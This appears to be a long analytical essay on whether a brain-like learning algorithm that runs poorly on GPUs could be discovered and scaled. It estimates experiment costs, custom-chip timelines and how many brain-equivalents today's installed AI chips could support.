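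Suppose a team rents 100 H100s for a month. The 72,000 chip-hours cost $144,000 at $2 an hour. At 40 percent utilization, the chips perform about 10^23 FLOP, enough for 1,000 experiments of 10^20 FLOP each. If the team works on a challenger with a P of 30, the same chips perform only 3.4 × 10^21 useful FLOP. The team can then run 34 experiments of the original size, or 1,000 experiments about one-thirtieth that size.

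With fewer experiments, the team can't tune the algorithm as well. Five settings with three possible values each have 243 combinations. A thousand experiments are enough to try every combination four times, but 34 are enough to try only about one in seven. Results also arrive more slowly. An experiment that would have taken a day takes a month, so ten experiments that each depend on the previous result take ten months instead of ten days.

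Smaller experiments are a problem if the challenger's compute advantage, A, depends on scale. For example, a challenger might only equal the incumbent in a run of 10^18 FLOP, but its advantage might then grow as fast as the transformer's did over the LSTM, by a factor of about 2.4 for each tenfold increase in the size of its run. The table gives the chip time this challenger would need, relative to the incumbent's, to reach the same loss.

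| Challenger's run | A | Relative chip time if P is 1 | Relative chip time if P is 30 | Price of the run if P is 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^18 FLOP | 1 | 1 | 30 | $42 |
| 10^19 FLOP | 2.4 | 0.41 | 12 | $420 |
| 10^20 FLOP | 6.0 | 0.17 | 5.0 | $4,200 |
| 10^21 FLOP | 15 | 0.07 | 2.1 | $42,000 |
| 10^22 FLOP | 36 | 0.03 | 0.84 | $420,000 |

The penalty raises the challenger's break-even point from a 42-minute run on a single H100 to a run that costs about $270,000. Even if the team spent its whole month on one run, the challenger would need 1.3 times the incumbent's chip time, so it would look worse in every test the team could afford.

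The team also has to compete with a baseline that others have tuned for years. If poor settings make the challenger use three times as many FLOP as it should, it breaks even only in a run that costs about $14 million, where a well-tuned version would have an A of 90.

A careful team could avoid much of this by counting FLOP instead of hours. Even the badly tuned version would then show a twofold saving in a run that costs about $13,000, and the team could fit a curve to several runs and extrapolate, as Gundlach and colleagues did. But if the advantage began at 10^21 FLOP instead of 10^18, the same evidence would cost $13 million. A saving in FLOP would also persuade only people who believe that better software or new chips will later remove the penalty.

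### Whether insight is the real limit

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes says he thinks progress toward AGI is limited by "researchers playing with toy models", not by a shortage of chips. Neuroscientists have dozens of theories about what each layer of the cortex does, all of which disagree. Some come with simulations, but these have no practical uses. Byrnes reasons that a correct and complete theory would produce a simulation that could do everything the cortex does.

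He also expects researchers to make the algorithm faster and more parallel early on, while it still seems irrelevant. He argues that nobody would start a year-long training run if a few months of programming could shorten it. If he is right, researchers would run most of the later experiments at a lower P than the first ones.

The toy simulations' failure fits Byrnes's view, but even a correct theory could give disappointing results in a simulation that was too small. The size needed depends on how much computation the brain does. At the bottom of Byrnes's range, an upbringing takes about 10^20 FLOP, and the team with 100 H100s could train a complete system in 21 hours even at a P of 30. At 10^23 FLOP, which follows from his upper bound for the brain, one complete run at the same P would take the team 2.4 years. A small team is therefore limited by insight in the first case and by computation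 in the second.

Small experiments may also be unimpressive because Byrnes's algorithm would have to learn from scratch, as AlphaZero did, whereas language models acquire skills quickly by imitating human text. He expects it to attract little attention or money until it does something that language models can't. That might be inventing a grammatical language. In one of his examples, children who grow up without such a language invent one, as happened with Nicaraguan Sign Language, but a language model trained without any grammatical text would not. A test of this kind could reveal a good algorithm without comparing how well systems predict text, though nobody knows how small a system could pass it.

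### Growing budgets and stalled scaling

Growing computing budgets should make some algorithms easier to find. Forethought argues that when a method's advantage over a well-tuned baseline grows with scale, larger experiments show that advantage more clearly, so researchers need less judgment to notice it. In its example, nobody has invented the transformer by 2026. Someone who then wrote a very bad one might find it only 100 times better than an LSTM instead of 1,000 times, but could hardly overlook the improvement. With a 100-fold advantage, it would still be about three times cheaper than the LSTM at a P of 30.

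How soon growth makes up for the penalty depends on who is searching. If a company's experiments grow fivefold a year, as the largest training runs do, that growth offsets a thirtyfold penalty in about two years. A university group with a fixed budget gains only from cheaper chips. With performance per dollar rising by a factor of 1.49 each year, the group needs eight and a half years to offset the same penalty, or longer if the improvement is mostly in matrix circuits that its algorithm can't use.

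Large companies may not want to look for a new algorithm while their current methods still work. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander writes that new paradigms won't be necessary as long as language models keep improving with scale, and that leading laboratories "won't risk pursuing them". He expects that if scaling stalled, there would be a few months of confusion while the laboratories tried proposals "they already have lying around", and progress would then continue from where it had stopped.

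A few months might be enough to test proposals that run well on GPUs. But at a P of 30, a trial that would otherwise take a week takes seven months, unless the laboratory gives it more chips. Existing proposals are also likely to be ones that somebody had the resources to test, which favors methods that fit current hardware.

Alexander also estimates how long a new paradigm might take to appear, using Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb by which something that has lasted a years has a t / (a + t) chance of ending within the next t years. Language models based on transformers are nine years old, so the rule gives a 25 percent chance of an equally important advance within three years and a 50 percent chance within nine. For an advance as large as deep learning, which he dates to 2010, the corresponding figures are about five and sixteen years. He expects the true times to be shorter because the number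 of researchers is growing. But the rule doesn't account for hardware, and both of his examples ran well on GPUs, so its estimates may be too short for a method that doesn't.

### Laboratories looking for something else

Some companies are already looking for new approaches, even though scaling has not stalled. According to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* (2026), OpenAI has hired Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, to study new designs. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, thinks there is about an even chance that AGI still needs one or two big ideas. Investors have put more than $3 billion into startups trying other approaches.

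The last column of the table shows how many trials of 10^23 FLOP each company could run at a P of 30 if it used all the money it had raised to rent H100s at $2 an hour.

| Company | Raised | Approach | Results | Possible trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMI Labs (Yann LeCun) | Over $1 billion | World models that predict an abstract summary of what happens next instead of every pixel or word | None reported; at Meta, a robot using an earlier version of the design moved objects it had not seen before | Over 240 |
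| Ineffable Intelligence (David Silver) | Over $1 billion | Reinforcement learning without human data | No product | Over 240 |
| World Labs (Fei-Fei Li) | $1 billion | World models that generate interactive scenes | Realistic scenes that lack a deeper grasp of physics | About 240 |
| Odyssey | $310 million | General-purpose world models | "Sort of GPT-2 equivalents", according to its chief executive | About 70 |
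| Unreasonable Labs | $13.5 million | Language models combined with symbolic reasoning | A design for a strong, light sheet modeled on a butterfly's wing | 3 |

World models have produced limited results so far. When a journalist at Transformer and her editor gave the butterfly-wing problem to Claude Opus 4.8, it produced something similar that looked passable to them. World models also need far more data to improve, and that data is harder to collect than text. Some startups pay people to film themselves cooking and doing laundry.

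With a billion dollars, a laboratory could afford hundreds of full-length trials of a brain-like algorithm, even one that used GPUs poorly. If each trial took 10^24 FLOP, it could still afford 24 trials. Computation would not be its main obstacle unless the brain does much more than 10^15 FLOP/s. But most of this money is going to world models and reinforcement learning, which still use layered neural networks, so it may fund few tests of algorithms that fit GPUs much worse.

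### The Riemann hypothesis as an analogy

Byrnes compared the search for a better algorithm to the Riemann hypothesis, which was still unproved when he wrote. He asked whether it would have been proved if companies had spent billions of dollars on it, and answered, "Maybe! But not necessarily". He gave the same answer to whether a proof so hard to find must be complicated, since many proofs look elegant in hindsight.

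Levent Alpöge released his claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis on November 20, 2026, in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) collects early reports about how he did it. Alpöge guided Claude through months of attempts, and written versions of the argument ran to more than 250,000 pages. One number theorist said the proof draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years.

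Five days later, Anthropic staff and Claude posted a version about 220 times shorter, at 76,000 lines (Rubinstein 2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*). Rubinstein's draft explanation for human readers is 265 pages long and still leaves important steps unproved. So far this is not the elegant idea Byrnes had in mind, though someone may still find a simpler proof.

The Riemann hypothesis now gives some support to the opposite view, that one expert working with AI can solve within months a problem that had gone unsolved for more than a century. Hardly anyone expected this. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who noted that a week earlier forecasters had still expected a proof in 2035. Forecasts of when someone will find a better learning algorithm may be just as unreliable.

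Yudkowsky expects the same methods to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including the improvement of AI itself. But testing a learning algorithm takes much more computation than testing a proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities report in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that they certified Alpöge's proof by computer a day after he released it. No program can certify in this way that a learning algorithm will produce a capable system. Somebody has to train the system to find out, and a P of 30 makes each training run take thirty times as much chip time.

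If AI supplies ideas faster than people can test them, computation limits the search and the penalty matters more. Suppose an AI system gave 1,000 new algorithms a month, all with a P of 30, to the team with 100 H100s. Each algorithm would get a run of 3.4 × 10^18 FLOP. At that size, the scale-dependent challenger described earlier has an A of only 1.6 and takes 19 times as much chip time as the incumbent, so the team might well discard it.

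AI can reject some ideas without any training run. On the day Alpöge released his proof, another mathematician posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, and readers using AI found problems in it within hours. AI might sort through rival theories of the cortex in a similar way. Byrnes thinks that once people understand the brain's algorithm in outline, the details in some 100,000 neuroscience papers will quickly become useful. An AI that can read all those papers might also be able to work out the outline itself.

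### AI systems as researchers

Mathematics was also a large part of why Dwarkesh Patel changed his mind. Earlier in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In November he wrote that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years at most, and possibly within a couple of months. He argues that AI already does well in mathematics by trying things persistently and connecting ideas from neighboring fields, and that the same strengths are useful in AI research. Companies also don't need a theory of why a new training recipe works, as long as it does.

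His example is the transformer. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas has told him that people could have invented it two years earlier from ideas that were already circulating. The transformer suited GPUs well, so if Douglas is right, poor hardware fit does not explain those two years. AI could plausibly shorten this kind of delay. A delay caused by slow experiments would be harder to remove, although AI could help by writing better kernels for each new algorithm.

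One critic objected that AI can improve a score only after somebody has defined a good measure. Patel replied that pretraining already has a clear one, the loss on text the model has not seen. He also proposed measures that suit any approach, such as how fast a system masters an unfamiliar video game, or whether a system trained only on texts up to 1700 could work out general relativity.

Measuring progress by loss on text favors systems built to predict text, so AI researchers who try to lower that loss will mostly improve language models rather than a challenger. Patel says the gains from better pretraining data have come mainly from filtering text and generating synthetic text. If AI automates that work first, the incumbent will improve faster and the challenger will need a larger A.

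Even researchers who think a new paradigm is necessary disagree about whether language models could find it. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind scientist who runs the nonprofit Convergent Research, told the publication Transformer that language models might invent a way to learn continuously. He doesn't expect it soon, because he thinks leaving the current paradigm will be too hard for them. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Patel quotes, likewise sees very little evidence that AI can find profound new fields of mathematics, as opposed to proofs. Patel answers that AI has solved famous problems without that ability.

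Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks it unlikely that, within three years, AI systems with a fixed supply of chips and a roughly fixed supply of real-world data could improve AI so fast that ten years of progress took six months. In a debate with Daniel Kokotajlo hosted by Patel, he said he sees too little evidence that each improvement would lead to enough further improvement. Kokotajlo expects weaknesses such as data inefficiency to "melt away" once AI does all the research.

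If Erdil is right that computation limits AI researchers, an algorithm with poor hardware fit is among the hardest things for them to find. But a large company could afford to test many such algorithms. A thousand experiments of 10^20 FLOP each, at a P of 30, would cost about $4.2 million in chip time, less than the hourly average of OpenAI's 2026 compute budget.

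## How quickly chips can be built for a new algorithm

A learner with private weights cannot run faster on a GPU than the memory delivers those weights, however good its software. A custom chip, designed for one algorithm or a narrow family of algorithms, could get around this limit by keeping each weight next to the circuits that use it. AI has shortened the time needed to design custom chips, but factories still need many months to make and package them. Designing and producing large numbers of chips for a new algorithm would probably take two to four years.

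### From specification to volume production

The times below are rough figures for a large AI chip. Several stages overlap, and it usually takes 18 to 24 months to go from initial design to tape-out.

| Stage | What happens | Usual time | What can shorten it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | Engineers decide what the chip will calculate, in which number formats and with how much memory | 3 to 6 months | AI that compares alternatives |
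| Logic design | They describe the circuits in a hardware programming language | 6 to 12 months | Reused designs; AI |
| Verification | They simulate the circuits to find errors | Alongside logic design, plus a few months | AI; tests from earlier chips |
| Layout | They arrange and wire billions of transistors | 3 to 6 months | Reused blocks; AI |
| Tape-out | They send the finished design to the factory, which makes masks, the stencils for each layer | Weeks | Very little |
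| Fabrication | The factory builds up the layers on silicon wafers | 3 to 5 months | Priority at the factory; a simpler process |
| Packaging | A factory joins the processor to its memory | 1 to 2 months | A design without stacked memory |
| Testing | Engineers run the first chips and correct faults | 3 to 9 months | AI, in part |
| Software | Programmers write kernels and other tools | From before tape-out until long after | AI |
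| Volume production | Factories increase output | 6 to 12 months | Capacity reserved in advance |

Most of the cost comes before fabrication. The consulting firm International Business Strategies has estimated that designing a complex chip costs about $540 million for a 5-nanometer manufacturing process and about $50 million for the older 28-nanometer process. Masks for a leading process add tens of millions of dollars. Mistakes are therefore expensive. In a 2024 industry survey by Siemens and Wilson Research, only 14 percent of custom-chip projects got a fully working chip on the first attempt, and the rest had to correct the design and wait for the factory again.

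AI is taking on more of the design work. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that its models had improved circuits in its own chip and in processor cores based on RISC-V, an open standard. OpenAI is also working with Synopsys, a leading supplier of chip-design software, to build a model that operates design tools (Uko, 2026, *OpenAI and Synopsys partner to build "GPT-Synopsys" for autonomous chip design*).

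Later stages depend on a few suppliers. Three companies make nearly all high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory used in leading AI chips. TSMC makes most of the processors and also does much of the advanced packaging. A newcomer with a finished design would have to compete with Nvidia and Google for this capacity.

### Jalapeño's nine months

In June 2026, OpenAI announced Jalapeño, a chip for running language models that it had developed with the chip company Broadcom (OpenAI, 2026). The companies went from initial design to tape-out in nine months, about half the usual time. *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026) puts the time at about 16 months, counting from when OpenAI began hiring the team. The whole program takes much longer than 16 months.

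| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| Mid-2024 | OpenAI begins to hire the team |
| About February 2025 | Initial design begins, if the nine months are counted back from tape-out |
| November 2025 | Tape-out |
| About May 2026 | Engineers start work on the first chips |
| August 2026 | First published results; a revised version is in the factory |
| End of 2026 | Planned start of deployment |
| Late 2027 | Most of the planned production |

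Even if AI had designed the chip in a day, deployment would have started about 13 months after tape-out, and most of the chips would have arrived about two years after tape-out. Engineers had no chip to test for roughly the first six months.

OpenAI's *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) credits AI with speeding up design, measurement and verification. Shan and colleagues report the company's figures for the circuits, an 8 percent reduction in the area of the vector units and 10 percent in that of the matrix units. These gains are useful but don't explain how the design time was halved. Futurum Group's *Jalapeño in Nine Months* gives much of the credit to Broadcom, which had spent a decade developing packaging and years making custom chips for other customers. A challenger could hire Broadcom too, but there would be fewer existing circuits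 to reuse for an unusual algorithm.

The clearest gain from AI came in software. OpenAI's team used its Codex programming agent to get three models that were not in the original plan running well on the chip within two months. For selected parts of one model, the AI-written kernels ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as those written by human experts. AI did much worse in the kernel tests that gave it a single attempt, and this chip was new and had no established library. A chip built for a new algorithm would need the same kind of work.

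By early December 2026 there was no public sign that Jalapeño was in service. In August OpenAI still had to finish qualifying it for production, and Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) reported that the company expected only a limited number of systems by the end of the year. The Information's *OpenAI in Talks to Put Its ‘Jalapeño’ AI Chips in SB Energy* describes talks about installing about 300 megawatts of the chips in one data center. At 700 watts each, that is fewer than about 430,000 chips, because other equipment also uses some of the power.

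Jalapeño would not help much with training a challenger. OpenAI did not design it to train models, and Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* notes that the 4-bit numbers it uses to reach its highest speed may be too imprecise for training. Jalapeño's memory delivers 15.4 trillion bytes per second, less than a Rubin GPU's 19.2 trillion. A learner with private 16-bit weights could therefore run no faster than 15.4 trillion FLOP/s, even if the chip had suitable circuits. A designer can avoid this limit only by changing where the weights are stored.

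### Google's first TPU

Google's first Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) reached data centers in 2015, only 15 months after the project began. Norman Jouppi and colleagues, who built it, reported in 2017 that it ran neural networks 15 to 30 times as fast as the CPUs and GPUs of its generation. The team kept the design simple by using an established 28-nanometer process and ordinary memory, and by putting the chip on a card that fit into a disk-drive slot in Google's existing servers.

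The chip could not train networks, and a TPU that could followed in 2017. Training needs wider number formats, memory for intermediate results and faster links between chips, so the 15-month figure may be too low for a chip built for a new learning algorithm.

The first TPU also ran some of its intended networks far below its peak speed of 92 trillion operations per second. One convolutional network reached 86 trillion, but two LSTMs reached only 3.7 and 2.8 trillion, or about 3 to 4 percent of the peak. LSTMs made up 29 percent of the work Google planned for the chip. Memory bandwidth was the limit, and Jouppi and colleagues calculated that the memory used in GPUs at the time would have roughly tripled the chip's average speed. A custom chip can still run far below its peak if its designers get the balance between memory and arithmetic wrong.

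### Bitcoin's move to custom chips

Bitcoin miners compete to find a number that gives a suitable result when put through a fixed formula, or hash. They began with CPUs in 2009 and moved to GPUs in 2010. Some then switched to field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits a user can rearrange by loading a file. The first custom chips reached customers in January 2013.

| Hardware | In use from | Million hashes per joule |
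|---|---|---|
| AMD Radeon HD 5870 GPU | 2010 | About 2 |
| FPGA boards | 2011 | About 10 to 20 |
| Avalon, an early custom-chip machine | 2013 | About 100 |
| Antminer S9, a later custom-chip machine | 2016 | About 10,000 |

The first custom Bitcoin-mining chips were about 50 times as efficient as GPUs, even though Avalon's chips were made on a 110-nanometer process and the GPU on a much newer 40-nanometer one. The old process also kept the cost down, since a set of masks cost perhaps a few hundred thousand dollars. In late 2012, miners worldwide earned about 3,600 bitcoins a day, or $17 million a year at $13 each, which was enough to attract several chip makers. The further hundredfold gain in efficiency by 2016 came largely from newer processes.

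Building a chip for a new learning algorithm would be much harder than building one for Bitcoin. Bitcoin's formula had been a government standard since 2002 and needs almost no memory, so a designer can fill a chip with copies of one small circuit. Miners could also calculate their income before ordering a chip. A brain-like algorithm would need a great deal of memory, its formula would not be settled, and its inventor could not predict how much money a chip would earn.

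### One model per chip

The Canadian startup Taalas has specialized further than any of these companies. It builds a trained model's weights into the transistors, so the chip never has to fetch them. Its co-founder Bajic says in *The path to ubiquitous AI* that Taalas can turn a model it has never seen into a chip in two months. Its first product runs Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, at 17,000 tokens per second for each user. By the company's own measurements, that is nearly ten times as fast as the best alternatives, with a tenth of the power. A team of 24 spent $30 million on it. But the weights use only 3 or 6 bits, which lowers the quality of the answers. heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon* calls the chip a technology demonstrator.

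The two months do not include the time Taalas spent developing its general design, and the company was two and a half years old when it unveiled the product. According to CBINEWS's *AMD收购Taalas* (2026), only two of the chip's more than 100 layers change from one model to the next. A factory can presumably prepare the rest in advance. *AMD, 3조8000억원 규모 탈라스 인수 완료…AI 추론 공략* (박, 2026) reports that AMD completed its purchase of Taalas on November 17, 2026, for about $2.9 billion, nearly half of it conditional.

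A chip of this kind can't train a learner whose weights keep changing, because the weights are part of the hardware. Users can make only limited adjustments, by adding small sets of weights. The method would help a challenger only after training, by reducing running costs, and only if the developer was willing to stop the system from learning. Taalas's way of saving time may be easier to transfer, because a designer could keep most of the chip's layers the same and change a few for each new version of a learning algorithm.

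### Chips that already exist

Several research groups have built chips modeled on the brain, with memory and arithmetic close together and little activity when neurons are silent. These chips should suit a brain-like algorithm much better than GPUs do, but nobody has used one to train anything close to a leading model.

| Chip | Memory or size | Training on the chip |
|---|---|---|
| Loihi 2 (Intel, 2021) | Up to 1 million neurons and 120 million synapses | Adjustable rules that use signals available at each synapse; small networks only |
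| SpiNNaker 2 (Manchester and Dresden) | 152 small processors, with 2 GB of ordinary memory beside the chip | Any rule a programmer can write for the processors; small networks only |
| NorthPole (IBM, 2023) | 224 MB on the chip | None |

Alpha Renner and colleagues ran the entire backpropagation algorithm on the original Loihi and trained a small network to read handwritten digits. It got 95.7 percent right, whereas the GPU-trained network of Cireşan and colleagues had reached 99.65 percent in 2010. Another team used a SpiNNaker 2 prototype to train a network with 25,000 weights to recognize spoken commands. It reached 91 percent accuracy using 680 kilobytes of memory, and the team estimated that a V100 GPU would have used 12 times as much energy. Both experiments show that such chips can support learning, but the networks are too small to show how well the methods scale.

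NorthPole has the strongest results on practical tasks, all with networks trained on other hardware. On a standard image-recognition network, it processed 25 times as many images per joule as a GPU made with a comparable manufacturing process.

Capacity is a serious obstacle. A network with one Loihi 2 synapse for each of the brain's 10^14 synapses would need more than 800,000 chips, and Intel's largest system has 1,152. Byrnes thinks a brain-like algorithm could store its knowledge far more compactly. If so, a much smaller machine might be enough. The existing chips mainly offer tested circuits and programming tools, which could save a challenger perhaps a year of design but no manufacturing time.

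A developer can try a new circuit on an FPGA within days, without having a chip made. But Ian Kuon and Jonathan Rose found in 2007 that ordinary logic takes up about 35 times as much area on an FPGA as on a custom chip and runs three to four times slower. Memory is again the larger problem for a learner with private weights. AMD's Alveo V80, an FPGA card with high-bandwidth memory, has a memory bandwidth of about 0.82 trillion bytes per second, a quarter of an H100's. The learner would run more slowly on it than on a GPU unless the weights fit in the card's small on-chip memory. FPGAs are therefore most useful for testing a design before tape-out, and chip makers already use them for this.

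Cerebras's processors, which were not modeled on the brain, may offer the best head start. Each is made from an entire silicon wafer, and the third generation has 44 GB of on-chip memory with a bandwidth of 21,000 trillion bytes per second, about 6,300 times an H100's. A learner with up to 22 billion private 16-bit weights would fit on one wafer, and arithmetic would probably limit its speed before memory did. Cerebras has trained language models with up to 13 billion parameters on its machines, so the hardware can handle a full training run. Larger learners would be expensive, since one with 10^14 synapses would fill about 2,300 wafers at one byte per synapse.

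On-chip memory hardly benefits from the newest manufacturing processes. A memory cell takes up the same area in one of TSMC's main 3-nanometer processes as in its 5-nanometer process, and is only about 30 percent larger at 7 nanometers. If a new algorithm mostly needed on-chip memory, its chips could do without stacked memory and use an older process, where design costs are lower and there is less competition for capacity.

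### When a custom chip pays for itself

Suppose a company spends C a year on chip time for an algorithm, expects to use it for T years, and could cut the cost of the same work by a factor of r with a custom chip. Without the chip, it pays C × T. With the chip, it pays C × T / r plus K, the cost of the chip program. The program is worthwhile if

K < C × T × (1 − 1/r)

For example, a company might spend $300 million a year running a challenger algorithm on GPUs and consider a $500 million chip program. If the chip cut running costs tenfold and stayed in use for three years, it would save $810 million in running costs. Including the chip program, the company would pay $590 million instead of $900 million, a net saving of $310 million.

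The saving depends much more on the size of the compute bill than on how badly the algorithm fits GPUs. In the next table, K is still $500 million and T is still three years.

| Cost reduction (r) | Yearly spending needed to break even |
|---|---|
| 1.5 | $500 million |
| 2 | $333 million |
| 10 | $185 million |
| 100 | $168 million |

If a custom chip removed the whole penalty and cost as much as a GPU, r would equal P. Raising P from 10 to 100 would then lower the break-even spending by less than a tenth. A small laboratory whose algorithm runs a hundred times too slowly on GPUs would still spend too little on compute to recover the cost of a $500 million chip.

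For language models, r is much lower because GPUs already suit them. OpenAI measured 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt on its Jalapeño chip as on Nvidia's Blackwell systems. Shan and colleagues found that Jalapeño's output per dollar was almost the same as that of the newer Rubin, although only the Rubin system was using speculative decoding, which cuts the cost of a token three- to fivefold. OpenAI can justify its own chip despite a small r because its compute bill is so large.

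The rule assumes that the chip works and that the algorithm doesn't change. If there is only an even chance of both, the expected saving in the example falls to $405 million, less than the $500 million cost of the program. A cheaper program can be worthwhile at much lower odds. A laboratory that spends $50 million a year would save $135 million over three years at an r of 10, so a $30 million program like Taalas's would be worth trying even with a one-in-four chance of success. The rule also holds the amount of work fixed, so it undervalues a chip that lets a laboratory train systems it could not otherwise afford.

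The rule also leaves out delay. If the chip takes three years and removes a P of 100, the challenger improves its position against the incumbent only if G, the incumbent's yearly efficiency gain, is below about 4.6. At a G of 10, the incumbent would improve 1,000-fold while the challenger waited for a hundredfold gain.

### A market before a chip

Custom chips have so far followed demand. Google built its first TPU for networks it was already running, after calculating that three minutes of voice search a day per user would double the computing capacity it needed. Bitcoin miners had a fixed formula and a daily income, Taalas starts from a finished model, and OpenAI had years of records of how people used its models. A challenger would have to settle its algorithm and find customers while still running on GPUs. Because the algorithm fits GPUs poorly, it would be slow and expensive to run,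 which would make it hard to justify building a custom chip.

AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said in July that no single kind of chip suits every purpose, but she expects GPUs to keep most of the market because they can support new models (권, 2026, *AMD, AI 추론용 맞춤칩 스타트업 '탈라스' 인수…엔비디아 추격*). An inventor who is still changing a learning algorithm every month needs that flexibility even more. A chip specified today would not be available in quantity for at least two years, and by then the inventor might have abandoned the version it was built for.

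If Byrnes is right that superintelligence would take no more than about 30 person-years of work after the first striking results, custom chips would arrive too late to affect the outcome, and the algorithm would have to succeed on the chips already in data centers. Thirty researchers could do that work in a year at most if it divided well among them. OpenAI allowed more time than that between Jalapeño's tape-out and its first deployment.

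Designers could start on hardware earlier by fixing only the features that many brain-like algorithms would share, such as weights stored beside the arithmetic circuits, and leaving the learning rule programmable, as Intel did with Loihi 2. Language models are also creating demand for faster memory, because memory bandwidth limits how fast they generate text. A learner with private weights would benefit just as much from faster memory.

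A large AI company could also build the chip without waiting for customers. A $500 million program would cost less than OpenAI spends on compute in four average days of 2026. The company would still need a reason to choose one unproven algorithm over the others, and the most convincing evidence would be GPU experiments in which the algorithm's FLOP savings kept growing as the experiments got larger.

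## How much computing power existing GPUs would give a new algorithm

Custom chips would take years to arrive, so a new algorithm would have to start on chips that companies have already installed. The total speed of those chips is fairly well known, but the number of copies of a human-level system they could run is much less certain. That number depends on the utilization penalty, P, how compactly the algorithm stores what it learns, and who controls the chips.

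### The count in late 2026

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chip makers had sold about 20 million H100 equivalents (H100e) by the end of 2025. A chip's H100e is its peak speed with 8-bit numbers divided by the H100's. About 16 million H100e were running by then if chips take three months to install, or about 12 million if they take six.

Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold over the latest year. At that rate, sales would reach about 52 million H100e by the end of December 2026. A second calculation gives nearly the same result. The stock tripled in 2025, so about 13 million of the 20 million H100e were new that year. Epoch AI finds that new capacity grows about 2.5-fold a year, which would add 33 million in 2026, for a total of 53 million. Allowing one quarter for installation,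 roughly 40 million H100e are running now.

This figure could easily be off by a third. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives most of its estimates a 90 percent interval that spans a factor of about two, and it doesn't subtract retired chips. It also covers only chips made for AI, so it leaves out gaming GPUs. Growth has also slowed. Epoch AI's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* puts the average since 2022 at 3.3-fold a year.

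Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of these chips at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google alone owned about a quarter. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips from cloud providers.

### From chips to brain-equivalents

A brain-equivalent is enough computing power to do what one human brain does, in real time. The conversion is

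brain-equivalents = chips × peak FLOP/s × utilization ÷ the brain's FLOP/s

Ten million H100s at 40 percent utilization perform 4 × 10^21 FLOP/s. If the brain does 10^14 to 10^15 FLOP/s, that is 4 to 40 million brain-equivalents. A P of 100 reduces that to 40,000 to 400,000. The table repeats the calculation for 40 million H100 equivalents.

| Brain's FLOP/s | P of 1 | P of 10 | P of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
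| 10^12 | 16 billion | 1.6 billion | 160 million |
| 10^14 | 160 million | 16 million | 1.6 million |
| 10^15 | 16 million | 1.6 million | 160,000 |
| 10^17 | 160,000 | 16,000 | 1,600 |

Byrnes's figure of hundreds of millions of human-level AGIs would hold only if the algorithm fit GPUs about as well as language models do, or if the brain's computation were well below 10^14 FLOP/s. If P is 100 and the brain performs 10^15 FLOP/s, today's GPUs would support about as many brain-equivalents as a small city has people.

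Similar hardware would run far more agents based on language models. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates that the chips produced over the next two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents based on today's most capable models, or billions based on cheaper ones. A new algorithm that runs very inefficiently on GPUs would have to do something those agents can't.

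With H100s at $2 an hour, the same conversion puts the cost of one brain-equivalent at $0.50 to $5 an hour without a penalty, $5 to $50 with a P of 10, and $50 to $500 with a P of 100. The system could replace many engineers at a profit at $50 an hour, but at $500 it would have to do the work of a highly paid specialist or solve problems that nobody else can to be worth the cost.

### When memory runs out first

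A system also has to fit in the chips' memory. If each of the brain's 10^14 synapses takes one byte, a single learner needs 100 TB, which would fill about 1,250 H100s with 80 GB each. But Byrnes estimates that a brain holds at most 100 billion bits of learned information, or 12.5 GB, so one H100 could hold six such learners.

At 80 GB per H100e, the fleet has enough memory for 32,000 of the larger learners or 256 million of the smaller ones. If the brain does 10^14 to 10^15 FLOP/s, memory limits the number of larger learners even at a P of 100, while speed limits the number of smaller ones even with no penalty. Whether existing chips could run as many learners as a town has people, or as many as a large country has, therefore depends partly on how much memory each learner needs, which neuroscientists can't yet measure.

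An estimate from actual sales is similar. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) reports that Nvidia had sold about 27,000 racks of its GB200 chips, with 13.4 TB of memory per rack, and 21,000 racks of the newer GB300, with 20.7 TB per rack. Together, these racks provided roughly 40 percent of the world's AI computing speed at the end of 2025. Their memory could hold about 8,000 learners at one byte per synapse, or 64 million at Byrnes's figure.

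The limit of 32,000 applies to the number of separate learners, each with its own weights, not to the total amount of thinking. Even with a P of 100, the fleet is fast enough for 160,000 to 1.6 million brain-equivalents, so 32,000 learners could each run at 5 to 50 times human speed. Each learner would be spread over 1,250 chips that constantly exchange signals. If the algorithm updates its neurons every 10 milliseconds of brain time, running it 50 times faster leaves 0.2 milliseconds for each update, which is demanding but not obviously impossible.

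Developers could also stop the system from learning and let many copies share one set of weights. Memory would then matter much less, although each copy would still need space for its own recent thoughts, as a language model does for each conversation. At 40 percent utilization, 1,250 chips are fast enough to run 500 to 5,000 brain-equivalents.

Byrnes's compact storage could also reduce the penalty. A system that performs 10^14 FLOP/s with 12.5 GB of weights does 8,000 FLOP per second for each byte it stores. If it updates its neurons 100 times a second, it does 80 FLOP per byte at each update, compared with 1 for the private-weight learner. By the roofline rule, an H100 could then reach 27 percent of its 16-bit peak, or about 9 percent if it had to read every weight twice and write it back once per update. P would be between 1.5 and 4.4.

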